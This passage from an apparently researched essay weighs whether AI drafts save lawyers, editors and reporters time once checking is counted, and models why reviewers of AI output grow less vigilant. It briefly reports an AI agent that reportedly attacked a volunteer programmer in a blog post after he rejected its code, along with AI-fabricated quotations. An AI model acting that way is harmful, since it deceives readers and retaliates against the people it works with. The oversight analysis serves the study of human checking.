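A practising lawyer has more reason to check than the students in these trials, who didn't risk a fine, a licence or a client's case. She might therefore spend longer checking, but she may also read decisions faster. There is little evidence from practitioners. Nielsen and colleagues mention a field study by Chien and Kim (2024) in which legal professionals reported higher productivity with AI, but the researchers didn't observe it directly. Worledge and colleagues cite a test in which four software lawyers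 saved substantial time, but the researchers didn't quantify the effect on accuracy.

A better trial would ask practising lawyers to write comparable briefs by hand and with AI. An independent reader would check every citation and return each brief for correction until it passed. Briefs written either way would then have to meet the same standard, and the total time would include the checking and corrections that a court expects.

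### Why highlighting helped and summaries didn't

Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways AI can help someone read a document, by summarizing it and by marking passages. They used a tool that Thomson Reuters already used commercially. For each complaint, it wrote a one-sentence summary, for example that the defendant had wrongly tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false information. It also shaded the words of the complaint in blue, with darker shading for words that had more influence on the summary.

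The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups, which got no AI, the summary, the highlighting, or both. Everyone read the same three complaints, about race discrimination at work, a breach of a company's operating agreement, and debt collection. They answered factual questions, such as the state in which a company had an address for service, and then judged whether the plaintiff should win. They could consult the complaint throughout. Students with both aids were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone.

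One explanation is that with highlighting, the reader still reads the complaint's own words, so she has no separate statement to check against it. Misplaced highlighting wastes a moment of her time but doesn't give her a false claim. A summary is another text to read, and she has to check it against the complaint if she wants to rely on it. That could also explain why adding the summary reduced the benefit of the highlighting.

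However, a one-sentence summary couldn't answer most of the factual questions, so the students had to read the complaint anyway. A longer summary might have saved them time, or led them to answer from it without checking the complaint. The trial can't show whether the summary was too short to help or took too long to verify.

An earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues (2021), which Nielsen and colleagues describe, directly timed the checking of summaries. Two legally trained employees reviewed the same tool's summaries for correctness and style. They took 148 seconds per complaint without highlighting and 83 with the blue shading. Highlighting the words that the summary and the complaint shared saved no time. Both kinds of highlighting kept the reader in the source, so keeping the reader there can't be enough to save time. The highlighting presumably also has to help the reader find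 the relevant passages. With only two reviewers, though, the difference could have had other causes.

Highlighting might also cause readers to miss things if they skip whatever the AI leaves unmarked. In a parallel study, Nielsen and colleagues found that students divided their time between the sections of a complaint in the same proportions with and without highlighting. That suggests they read faster throughout and didn't jump from one highlighted passage to the next.

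The trial provides little evidence about errors, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish. Of 100 random complaints, 58 met that standard. The summaries saved no time even though the lawyers had already screened out the bad ones and students weren't required to verify the rest. In ordinary use, a reader would also have to find out which summaries were wrong.

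### Search instead of answers in New Jersey

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, considered both generated answers and search. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* that experienced defenders first put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a set of documents. Although it worked from a small set of relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems. Some contained invented or incorrect references, while others missed a legal nuance or were incomplete.

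The office chose a search tool instead. It searches 2,896 of the office's appeal briefs from the past 25 years, along with internal documents and public directives. A defender types a question and gets passages that experienced colleagues wrote. AI also writes a short summary of each brief's legal issue and facts, but only to help her decide which briefs to open.

Mistakes in search results take less time to handle than mistakes in generated answers. A defender can dismiss an irrelevant passage in seconds but has to check that every sentence of a generated answer is supported. Defenders rated passages in three rounds of testing and judged 66% of them relevant. A brief with a third of its statements wrong would be useless, but a search tool can still save time when a third of the passages it returns are irrelevant.

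Other public defenders describe the same difference. One interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that, when read, don't support the stated principle. Another asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington's state code and got a wrong answer at first, but found the right one fairly quickly by working with it. A section of a code is short, so a lawyer can see almost at once whether it is the right one.

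Stammbach and colleagues didn't time the defenders, so their project doesn't show how much work the library saves. Newer models would probably give better answers than NotebookLM did. Sending case details to commercial generative tools could put client confidentiality at risk, which gave the office another reason to avoid them.

Search also does little to check completeness. The researchers tested eight standard search models on a public version of the task, and the best one placed only about 37% of the relevant passages among its first five results. A defender whose search doesn't turn up an argument can't conclude that nobody has made it. Old briefs may also rely on decisions that courts have since overturned, so the library includes internal alerts about such cases.

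## What newsroom trials measured

Journalists have mostly tested AI on short texts, such as a news brief or a summary of one meeting. An editor can often check a text like that in minutes, but a reporter can also write it quickly, so AI can save little time. Few of the trials timed both the checking and the writing by hand.

### Calendar entries turned into news briefs

Bay City News, a regional news service in the San Francisco Bay Area, keeps a staff-verified calendar of upcoming events. From August to October 2025, its overnight editor, Gabe Agcaoli, had Google's Gemini turn the calendar entries into news briefs of under 250 words. He gave Gemini 100 briefs by the service's writers as examples of style and told it to search the internet for context and explain why each event mattered. The news service didn't publish the briefs, but it released its findings in February 2026.

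| Subject | Time to produce and check a brief | What the editor mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Sports and community events | Under 5 minutes | Removed hype and stock phrases |
| Infrastructure and science | About 10 minutes | Checked technical claims |
| Politics and court cases | At least 10 minutes | Removed false context and invented details, corrected legal terms |

The worst draft concerned a procedural court hearing involving the San Mateo County sheriff. The advisory was simple, but Gemini added an entirely false backstory about confidential records, inmate deaths and a grand jury, which a second editor spent more than eight minutes removing. In a smaller error, Gemini called San Francisco's taxi medallions "now-worthless", which Agcaoli changed to "devalued" because the original wording was legally risky. Gemini also explained the science of buckling pavement in a brief about roadworks,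 and he needed about ten minutes to verify the explanation.

The newsroom concluded that its checking standards left "little or no time saved". Agcaoli wrote that he felt like an auditor, not a writer.

His prompt probably caused much of the extra work. If he had asked Gemini only to reword the calendar entry, he could have compared the two texts and deleted anything the entry didn't contain. But he had asked for outside context, so he had to research statements that weren't in the entry because they could still be true. A reporter writing the roadworks brief by hand might well have left out the science, and nobody would have had to verify it.

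The newsroom didn't publish how long such briefs take to write by hand, but Agcaoli's figures allow a rough estimate. Gemini worked well for more than half of the items. If six briefs in ten take five minutes with AI and the rest take ten, the average is seven minutes. If AI saves no time, a brief must also take about seven minutes by hand.

An average like this can hide time saved on some briefs. If every brief takes seven minutes by hand, AI saves at least two minutes on a basketball game and adds at least three on a court hearing. The newsroom could then save time by using Gemini only for sports and community events. Sorting the items would take almost no effort, because the calendar entry already gives the subject. However, the times are one editor's round figures, and a difference of a few minutes would change the result.

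### Text made from the newsroom's own stories

Bay City News had fewer problems in a second experiment, in which Gemini worked only from finished articles. Gemini chose five or six of the newsroom's roughly 30 daily stories and rewrote them as a script for a short podcast. Glenn Gehlke, who checked the results, found almost no factual errors. However, one script said that homelessness among young people and veterans had "thankfully" declined, an opinion that the newsroom's style doesn't allow.

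Checking a podcast took Gehlke at least 30 to 40 minutes, including logging errors for the engineers. Compiling the newsroom's written roundup by hand takes an editor about an hour, spent pasting in the stories, trimming them and proofreading. The newsroom suggested that handing over the job would save an hour a day, but half an hour of checking would halve that saving. The two products also differ. The editors' roundup appears twice a day and contains six to ten stories. The editors often chose different stories from Gemini, which missed an item about a special election in Sausalito. Gehlke could have confirmed every sentence of the script without noticing the omission.

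Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, gives AI an even narrower task. It doesn't currently let AI write articles, but a model writes a short version of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check. Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and that the editor's adds a minute or two (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). Vold estimates that writing the short version by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes.

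Two people together spend between just over one minute and four minutes checking a text that one person could have written in three to five, so AI could lose a minute or save almost four. If an editor would check a handwritten version anyway, the editor's time cancels out, and AI saves between one minute and almost five. Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix. Even if the reporter rewrote each of those from scratch, this would add only about half a minute per story on average.

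These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner isn't neutral, because he directs a research centre that receives funding from Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media. But he explains convincingly why checking takes little effort. The person who checks the summary has just written the story and knows what it should say. He contrasts this with a Workday survey of 3,200 office workers, who spent nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI on rework. In an office, the person who gets the AI draft often didn't do the work behind it and first has to find out what a correct version would look like. The survey isn't a direct comparison, because it relies on workers' own estimates and concerns longer documents.

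Schibsted also uses AI to reduce the number of drafts that people have to check. At its national newspaper VG, a model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 articles a day, and a second model reviews the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms using the system. At that rate, VG's journalists would avoid about 33 faulty suggestions a day, if the rejections were correct.

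Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what their checks cost, and none had measured it. In *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, Dungee (October 2026) found that researchers had written a lot about how journalists use AI but little about how newsrooms should evaluate the tools. A newsroom like Bergens Tidende could easily run a trial. For a month, it could randomly assign each story a handwritten or an AI-written short version, log the minutes reporters and editors spend on each, and count the corrections after publication.

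### A headline with the wrong verb

The press team of the journal *Science* ran a much longer trial, now mainly of historical interest. Each week the team sends reporters about five summaries of new studies, each 250 to 350 words long. For a year from around the end of 2023, it also had ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, summarise two studies a week that its writers had already covered. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, published a report on it in September 2025 and described it in two interviews.

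The team used three prompts, Fogarty reports in *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. The first was for a summary in lay language, the second for a precise summary that a high school student could follow, and the third for a summary that followed the team's own template. The writers barely changed the prompts during the year, except to tell ChatGPT to stop calling studies "groundbreaking". They covered about 64 papers and scored the summaries from one to five on questions such as whether they would fit into the weekly package. The average scores were all between two and three. The trial ended around the time the first reasoning models appeared, so current models might do much better.

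Eisenstadt's example of a bad result is a headline ChatGPT proposed about a study that had found a correlation between a higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia. The headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds."

The verb presents a correlation as a cause. If obesity increases the risk, preventing obesity should prevent some cases of schizophrenia. A correlation doesn't establish that, because something else, such as poverty, might make both more likely. Whether a study can rule out such explanations depends on whom the researchers studied, what they measured and what they adjusted for, which papers explain in the methods section. An editor who searched the paper for "schizophrenia" would find many sentences that seemed to support the headline. Eisenstadt said in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using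 AI to write releases* that she would have to read the entire study, including the methods, to catch the error, and that this would increase her workload.

However, someone who writes a press summary by hand also has to read the study. AI could therefore save only drafting time, as with the lawyer who had 25 cases to read, and Eisenstadt didn't think it saved any. She told Fogarty that the summaries needed more editing than she would bother to do.

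She didn't base this on timings. The writers who scored each summary had already read the study and written their own version. Eisenstadt chose them because a reader who doesn't know the study may not notice that a summary omits the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. This made the writers good at finding errors, but they also knew which summary came from ChatGPT and were comparing it with their own work. Because they already knew the studies, they could check the summaries much faster than an editor who had only the AI draft and an unread paper.

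ChatGPT did better with review articles, which survey a field, than with reports of new research. Eisenstadt thinks this is because reviews already contain an interpretation of the findings, which the model only has to condense. This fits the experience at Bay City News and Bergens Tidende, where AI made few errors when it shortened finished stories. Eisenstadt still doubted that summaries of reviews would save any time, because she would have wanted to check them so thoroughly.

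### Summaries of council meetings

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, tested chatbots on a task that takes much longer by hand. She and her colleagues gave four chatbots transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York State. In Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), she describes asking each one for short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500. The team used three prompts for each length and ran each prompt five times, producing 120 summaries per meeting. They compared these with summaries written by people.

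The short summaries from GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Perplexity Pro were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations, but those from Gemini 2.5 Pro weren't. The long summaries contained only about half of the facts in the human versions and more hallucinations than the short ones. Schellmann recommended using the long summaries only for background, for example when a reporter has no time to read the transcript. She also advised reporters to verify the facts in every summary. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may omit fewer facts.

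People took three to four hours to write each summary, and the chatbots took about a minute. These times exclude checking, which the team didn't measure. A reporter can check a short summary by searching the transcript for each name, vote or figure, which might take 20 minutes. That would still save more than two and a half hours.

The completeness check takes far longer, because the reporter has to read the whole transcript. At 150 spoken words a minute, a three-hour meeting produces about 27,000 words, which take 108 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. AI would still save between 72 minutes and a little over two hours if the summary needed no changes. But if half the important facts were missing, the reporter would have to add them and cut other material to make room. Writing a new summary could then be quicker, since she has just read the transcript.

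The figure of half may overstate how much important information the AI summaries missed. The human summaries were the standard, so an AI summary presumably scored lower for including different facts, even if some were just as newsworthy. Two reporters summarising a long meeting in 500 words would also choose somewhat different facts, so it would help to know how much their summaries overlapped.

The same problem affects Schellmann's second test, of tools that search for scientific papers. Her team gave five tools four award-winning papers, each with between 31 and 79 citations, and asked for related work. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the cited papers, and often none. The best result came from Semantic Scholar, which found about half of one paper's citations. A tool could suggest relevant papers that weren't cited, so a low score doesn't prove that its list was useless. But the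 tools also disagreed with each other, and most gave different results a few days later. A science reporter who wanted to know what other researchers thought of a new study could not have relied on any of these lists being complete, and would have had to do the search herself.

### What journalists said in a survey

Ponsford (2025), in *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed*, reports on a survey of 1,004 UK journalists. Among those who used AI every day, 59% said they spent too much time on low-level tasks, compared with 37% of those who never used it. The opposite might be expected if AI saved journalists a lot of time on routine work. Neil Thurman, one of the researchers, told Ponsford that AI might be "adding chores, as well as removing them".

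A gap of 22 percentage points in a survey of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it has at least three possible explanations. The survey's report, Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, discusses two. AI may create low-level work, such as cleaning data, writing prompts and checking output. Or journalists who already have too much of this work may turn to AI for help. In the second case, AI could be saving them time every day, and they would still complain more than colleagues who never had the problem.

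Some other feature of the job could also cause both the tedious work and the AI use. Among journalists who worked in five or more formats, such as text, video and graphics, 62% used AI at least monthly, compared with 48% of those who worked in one. Someone who works in five formats probably has more tedious tasks and more uses for AI.

The researchers questioned each journalist once, between August and November 2024, so they couldn't see whether anyone's workload had changed after that person started using AI. To find out, they would have to survey the same people before and after, or persuade a newsroom to give a tool to a random half of its staff first. The idea that AI adds work has some support. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, cites several earlier studies in which journalists increasingly took on the monitoring and quality control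 of AI systems.

The survey cannot show cause, and it provides little evidence about checking drafts. The journalists mostly used AI for transcription, translation and correcting grammar, and only 10% used it to write first drafts at least once a month. They also reported whether they did low-level work too often, which depends on what they expected of the job as well as how many hours the work took.

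### Cleveland's rewrite desk

Some newsrooms report clear gains. In January 2026, Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, started an "AI rewrite desk", where a specialist, Joshua Newman, uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, says reporters produce as many stories per week as before but have gained an extra day for reporting in the field, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

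Newman and the reporter both check each article, especially the quotations, which they have found the AI is most likely to get wrong. Atassi acknowledges that the drafts contain hallucinations but says that none has reached publication. As in Bergen, one of the checkers is the person who knows the material best. A reporter who interviewed a farmer will probably notice if the draft changes what he said, and she can check her notes if she is unsure.

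The extra day doesn't account for Newman's own time. If the desk frees one day a week for each reporter, it has to serve more than five to save the newsroom time overall, because Newman works five days a week. The editor-in-chief, Chris Quinn, may well think the desk is worthwhile even without a net saving, because he wants to get reporters away from their screens. Nobody has published timings, and the evidence for the extra day is the word of the editor who runs the project.

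The newsroom's earlier use of AI had the opposite effect. With tools that collected leads from the web and helped with first drafts, reporters ended up with more stories than they expected and spent more time typing than ever. A tool that saves time on every article can still leave reporters busier if it increases the number of articles.

Cleveland isn't unusual in reporting a gain. The Walter Cronkite School of Journalism's *A Field Report* catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. It concludes that tools used inside the newsroom generally improve efficiency, while chatbots and summaries aimed at readers have been far more prone to errors. The catalogue includes only projects that became public, and newsrooms have more reason to publicise a success than a tool they dropped. It therefore probably overrepresents successes, the opposite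 bias from Charlotin's database, which contains only failures.

One of the largest reported time savings came from Djinn, a tool that suggests possible stories to journalists at a Norwegian newspaper but doesn't write them. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, the journalists used to spend two to three hours a day looking through potential stories and now spend ten minutes. A poor suggestion takes only seconds to reject, as with the New Jersey defenders' search tool. The newspaper also says Djinn has found many stories it would previously have missed.

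### Fifty-two articles in a day

The business news site Quartz relies on one person for nearly all of its daily web articles. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under this reporter's name on 8 October 2026, covering subjects from dog breeds to drug research, and put the total at around 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles are rewrites of material from other sources.

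Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves just over nine minutes for each. Reading their roughly 20,000 words once, at 250 words a minute, takes 80 minutes, which leaves less than eight minutes per article for choosing a subject, reading the source, prompting the AI and correcting the draft. That may be enough to compare a short rewrite with a single source. At Bay City News, sports and community briefs took less than five minutes each. Political and legal briefs there took ten minutes or more, and at that rate 52 articles would take at least 8 hours 40 minutes. The Quartz articles are also longer than those briefs, at about 385 words on average. The reporter may work longer days, and colleagues may do some of the checking, so these estimates apply only to one person working alone for eight hours.

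The editors of Daily News, which launched in October 2026, face a similar constraint. Its AI tools write local news from transcripts of public meetings and government documents. By December it had 45 publications, 34 of them with a human editor, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*. Omar Billawala, a part-time lawyer, edits the San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland publications in four to six hours a day, an average of 80 minutes to two hours per city. Reading the full transcript of one three-hour council meeting would take 108 minutes, so he couldn't routinely check whether the AI had missed something important. In a town that no longer has a newspaper, though, AI may not save any manual work, because without it the meeting might not be covered at all.

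A few outlets publish with no human check. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes Redazione Zero, an Italian site where AI agents choose and write the stories and other agents check them, blocking any in which they find an error. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't review articles before they appear. This removes the human part of $V$ from the break-even condition, and the result then depends on how many errors the AI checkers miss and how much harm those errors do. To limit the harm, Salmeri doesn't let the site give medical advice or dosages, or report on crime or the courts, where a false statement about a named person can lead to a lawsuit. Court stories were among those that took the longest to check at Bay City News.

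## Why reviewers pass errors they could have caught

Errors also get through at publications where several people read a text before it appears. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about an apparent AI agent that had attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, in a blog post after he rejected its code. The article included quotes from Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, co-author Benj Edwards said he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of its actual words. The site removed the article that day. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief wrote that a review of recent work had found no further problems. The blog was public, so anyone could have found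 the error in seconds by searching it for a few of the quoted words.

The New York Times made a similar mistake with Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the newspaper printed an AI summary of his views as a quotation, using words he hadn't said. Nobody can search everything a politician has ever said, but an editor could have asked when and where he supposedly said the quotation and checked a recording or transcript.

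Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI's effect on truth, *The Future of Truth*, was published in May 2026 with 26 false quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and two days later the newspaper ran the story on its front page. Another of the 26 was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, whom Rosenbaum texted to confirm the corrected wording for the new edition.

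Checking the book's more than 400 citations would take about 33 hours, at a guess of five minutes each. That is a small addition to the 15 months that Rosenbaum says the editing took. But by his account, AI reworded some quotations during the editing, so someone who had checked those at the start would have found nothing wrong.

Errors can get through even in very short texts. When The Daily Beast tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories, an error got past the newsroom's guardrails (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

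### Editing without opening the source

An editor checks whether the text is clear, whether the argument follows, and whether paragraphs contradict each other. To verify a quotation, someone has to open the source. An invented quotation can pass all the editor's checks because AI writes fluent sentences that fit the surrounding passage. It may read better than a real one, since people often ramble when they talk. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to read.

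This matches Rosenbaum's experience. AI also gave him dead links, false reference numbers and quotations without a source, and these were easy to catch. Some errors that read smoothly survived. The 4,000 tracked changes show that the editors worked hard on the text, but not how many sources anyone opened.

Scientific reviewers can miss invented references for the same reason, since they can judge a paper's method and results without looking up its references. According to a study that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, leading conferences on AI and computer security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

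A reviewer also has to know whether she is checking a summary, which only has to be fair, or a quotation, which has to match the source word for word. Ars Technica and The New York Times each published a summary inside quotation marks. An editor who knew Poilievre's views well might have recognised them in the quotation and seen no reason to check the wording.

Adding readers doesn't help if none of them opens the source. Kyle Orland, who co-wrote the Ars Technica article, said he follows the site's ban on AI-generated text "to the best of my knowledge" when a story is published, but he evidently didn't know where his colleague's quotations came from.

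### Rare errors and relaxed reviewers

Even reviewers who know they should verify a text may become less thorough as AI improves, partly because errors become rarer and people are bad at spotting rare things. Naito cites a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, who found that people searching images often missed rare items. This probably matters little when a lawyer looks up every citation, because a database returns the same result however rare fabrications are. It could matter more when an editor reads a draft and checks only the statements that look doubtful.

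Reviewers may also put in less effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an earlier field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and got better at working with it. The weaker AI's errors weren't rare, so the experiment is better evidence about effort than about spotting unusual items.

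People don't always defer to a good AI. In a study of hundreds of radiologists, the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, but radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, explained in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

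### The price of keeping a reviewer alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that a reviewer may have a good reason to check less carefully. When the AI is nearly always right, careful checking seldom changes the result, so an employer who pays for results has to pay more and more for careful checking as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes their result.

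In this version, the AI's output is wrong with probability $p$. The reviewer chooses how much effort $e$ to make, which the employer can't see. Effort costs her $K(e)$, and if the output is wrong, she catches the error with probability $D(e)$. The final output is therefore correct with probability $1 - p + pD(e)$. If the employer pays $B$ for each correct output, the reviewer expects to gain

$$B\,(1 - p + p\,D(e)) - K(e)$$

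The reviewer gets $B(1-p)$ even if she submits the AI's output unchecked. Her effort affects only $BpD(e)$, which shrinks as the AI improves. To keep her effort the same, the employer has to raise $B$ in proportion to $1/p$.

Suppose a check takes $5 worth of the reviewer's effort and always finds the error, and an uncaught error costs the employer $20,000. If $p$ is the chance that the output contains an error, and the reviewer is paid $B$ only when no error gets through, checking raises her chance of being paid from $1-p$ to 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile for her only if $pB$ is more than $5.

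| AI error rate | Average loss per output without a check | Payment per correct output needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | More than $50 |
| 1% | $200 | More than $500 |
| 0.1% | $20 | More than $5,000 |

At a 1% error rate, a check that takes $5 of effort prevents an average loss of $200, so it is worth making. But the employer would have to pay more than $500 per output to get the check made this way, and would lose less money by skipping it. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms in this position may delay using AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

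Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of keeping reviewers alert grows without limit as errors become rarer, under any payment that depends only on whether outputs are correct, including schemes that use random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers. However, the minimum cost they prove for these more complicated schemes grows slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, $1/p$ rises a hundredfold, but this minimum rises only threefold if the reviewer doesn't mind risk. The proof therefore doesn't establish that every such scheme becomes too expensive in practice.

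The result also depends on the assumption that payments can't be negative. If the employer could charge the reviewer more than $500 for each error she missed, she would check even at an error rate of 1%, and she would pay nothing if she caught every error. Lawyers face something like this, since a court can fine them for a false citation. But the charge would still have to grow as errors became rarer, and a reviewer who sometimes missed errors would want higher pay to accept the risk. The argument applies better to someone paid to approve AI output than to a lawyer or reporter who signs the text.

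Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. Suppose the employer puts a known error in 5% of outputs and pays the reviewer $110 for each one she catches. Checking then earns her an average of $5.50 per output, more than the $5 it costs her, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to recognise them, so the employer could reuse the AI's past mistakes. A law firm or newsroom would also need a reliable way to remove any planted errors still in the text before it went out. It would learn what share of errors its reviewers catch.

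Firms can also give people more responsibility. In economist Susan Athey's model, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a firm may do better by letting a person make the final decision even when the AI would decide better, because that authority motivates the person to pay attention.

### When volume grows faster than accuracy

More errors can get through even if each text is less likely to contain one. In an example from Naito, AI leads people to send a review agency three times as many applications, while better screening makes wrong approvals half as likely. If the agency used to wrongly approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it would now wrongly approve 30 out of 3,000. The error rate would have to fall by more than two thirds for harmful approvals to drop below 20.

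Whether the total number of errors or the error rate matters more depends on who bears the harm. Someone who reads ten articles a day will encounter half as many errors if the error rate halves, even if newsrooms publish three times as many articles. But if each error defames a different person, three times as many articles at half the rate will harm 50% more people. The extra applications or articles may also do good, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

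Naito cites some evidence that volume can grow this fast. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A study of more than two million preprints found that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background.

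The agency example assumes that reviewers stay at least as accurate while handling three times the work. That is unlikely if they don't get more time. Suppose an editor checks 16 texts in an eight-hour day, spending 30 minutes on each, and one text in ten contains an error that takes ten minutes to find on average. By the search formula in Lijo's model, she catches about 95% of the errors and misses about eight in 100 working days. If she has to check 48 texts a day, she has ten minutes for each and catches only 63%. Even if the AI's error rate has halved, she now misses about 88 errors in 100 days. Quartz's reporter, with 52 articles under one byline in a day, would have even less time for each.

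Patent examiners show the same pattern. In the United States, a promotion can leave an examiner with fewer hours for each application. Research that Naito cites found that examiners then search less and grant more patents, and that fewer of those patents are valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps, but not for long if the workload keeps growing at a steady percentage. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito writes about institutions that can't control how much they receive, such as patent offices and courts. But a newsroom or law firm can avoid the problem by producing only as many AI drafts as it has time to check.

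### When better AI still means fewer errors

Better AI does not necessarily make the final text worse. The number of errors that get through is the number of texts, times the AI's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Better AI reduces the error rate, so more errors get through only if the other two numbers rise enough to outweigh that reduction. The figures in this table are invented.

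| Situation | Texts | AI error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Better AI, same checking | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Better AI, less careful checking | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Better AI, less careful checking, more texts | 3,000 | 5% | 20% | 30 |
| Much better AI, no checking, more texts | 3,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 3 |

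The damage from careless checking is limited, because at worst reviewers miss every error the AI makes. At the starting point, 1% of texts go out with an error. If the AI's error rate falls below 1% and the number of texts stays the same, the final texts will contain fewer errors even if nobody checks them. The best models already invent fewer than one in a thousand Thai statute sections when they cite from memory. That rate is per citation on a narrow task, though, and a brief with 25 citations has 25 chances to contain an error.

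Improvements in AI may save reviewers time without reducing the errors in the final texts. In Lijo's example where missing an error loses 600 minutes, a reviewer who minimises the total time lost to checking and missed errors spends about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about four minutes if 2% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after her check. She stops there because more checking would take more time than it saves, not because she is careless. The final texts contain fewer errors only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point she stops checking altogether.

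This reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. If she instead believed that 1% of drafts contained an error when 10% did, she would save about 12 minutes of checking and repair per draft but lose more than 33 minutes overall, because more errors would get through. If she thought the AI was wrong ten times as often as it is, she would lose only about seven minutes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which workers use the time they save to take on more projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, better AI always improves the combined results. If they overrate it, better AI makes the results worse over some range, because they cut their own effort too much. If they underrate it, they still benefit from better AI, but more slowly.

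People have to check many AI drafts before they can know that checking is no longer necessary. By Lijo's calculation, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. A newsroom that produces several AI briefs a day could do that within a few months, but a lawyer who writes two briefs a month would need more than 14 years, and the AI would have changed many times by then.

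### What makes people check more

In an experiment that Lijo re-analysed, management consultants passed more errors when they had AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also received an overview of how to write prompts took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right.

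The consultants may have overrated GPT-4, and the overview may have increased their confidence. Or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them. Lijo points out that the published results can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by telling some participants how often the AI was wrong and giving others a larger reward for a correct answer.

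There is experimental evidence that effort and rewards affect how people check AI output. According to Lijo, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what is at stake. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues attribute overreliance on AI partly to how people are rewarded. Cachon said in the Wharton discussion that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve the results. This fits the experience of the two legal employees who checked AI summaries faster when highlighting helped them find the relevant passages.

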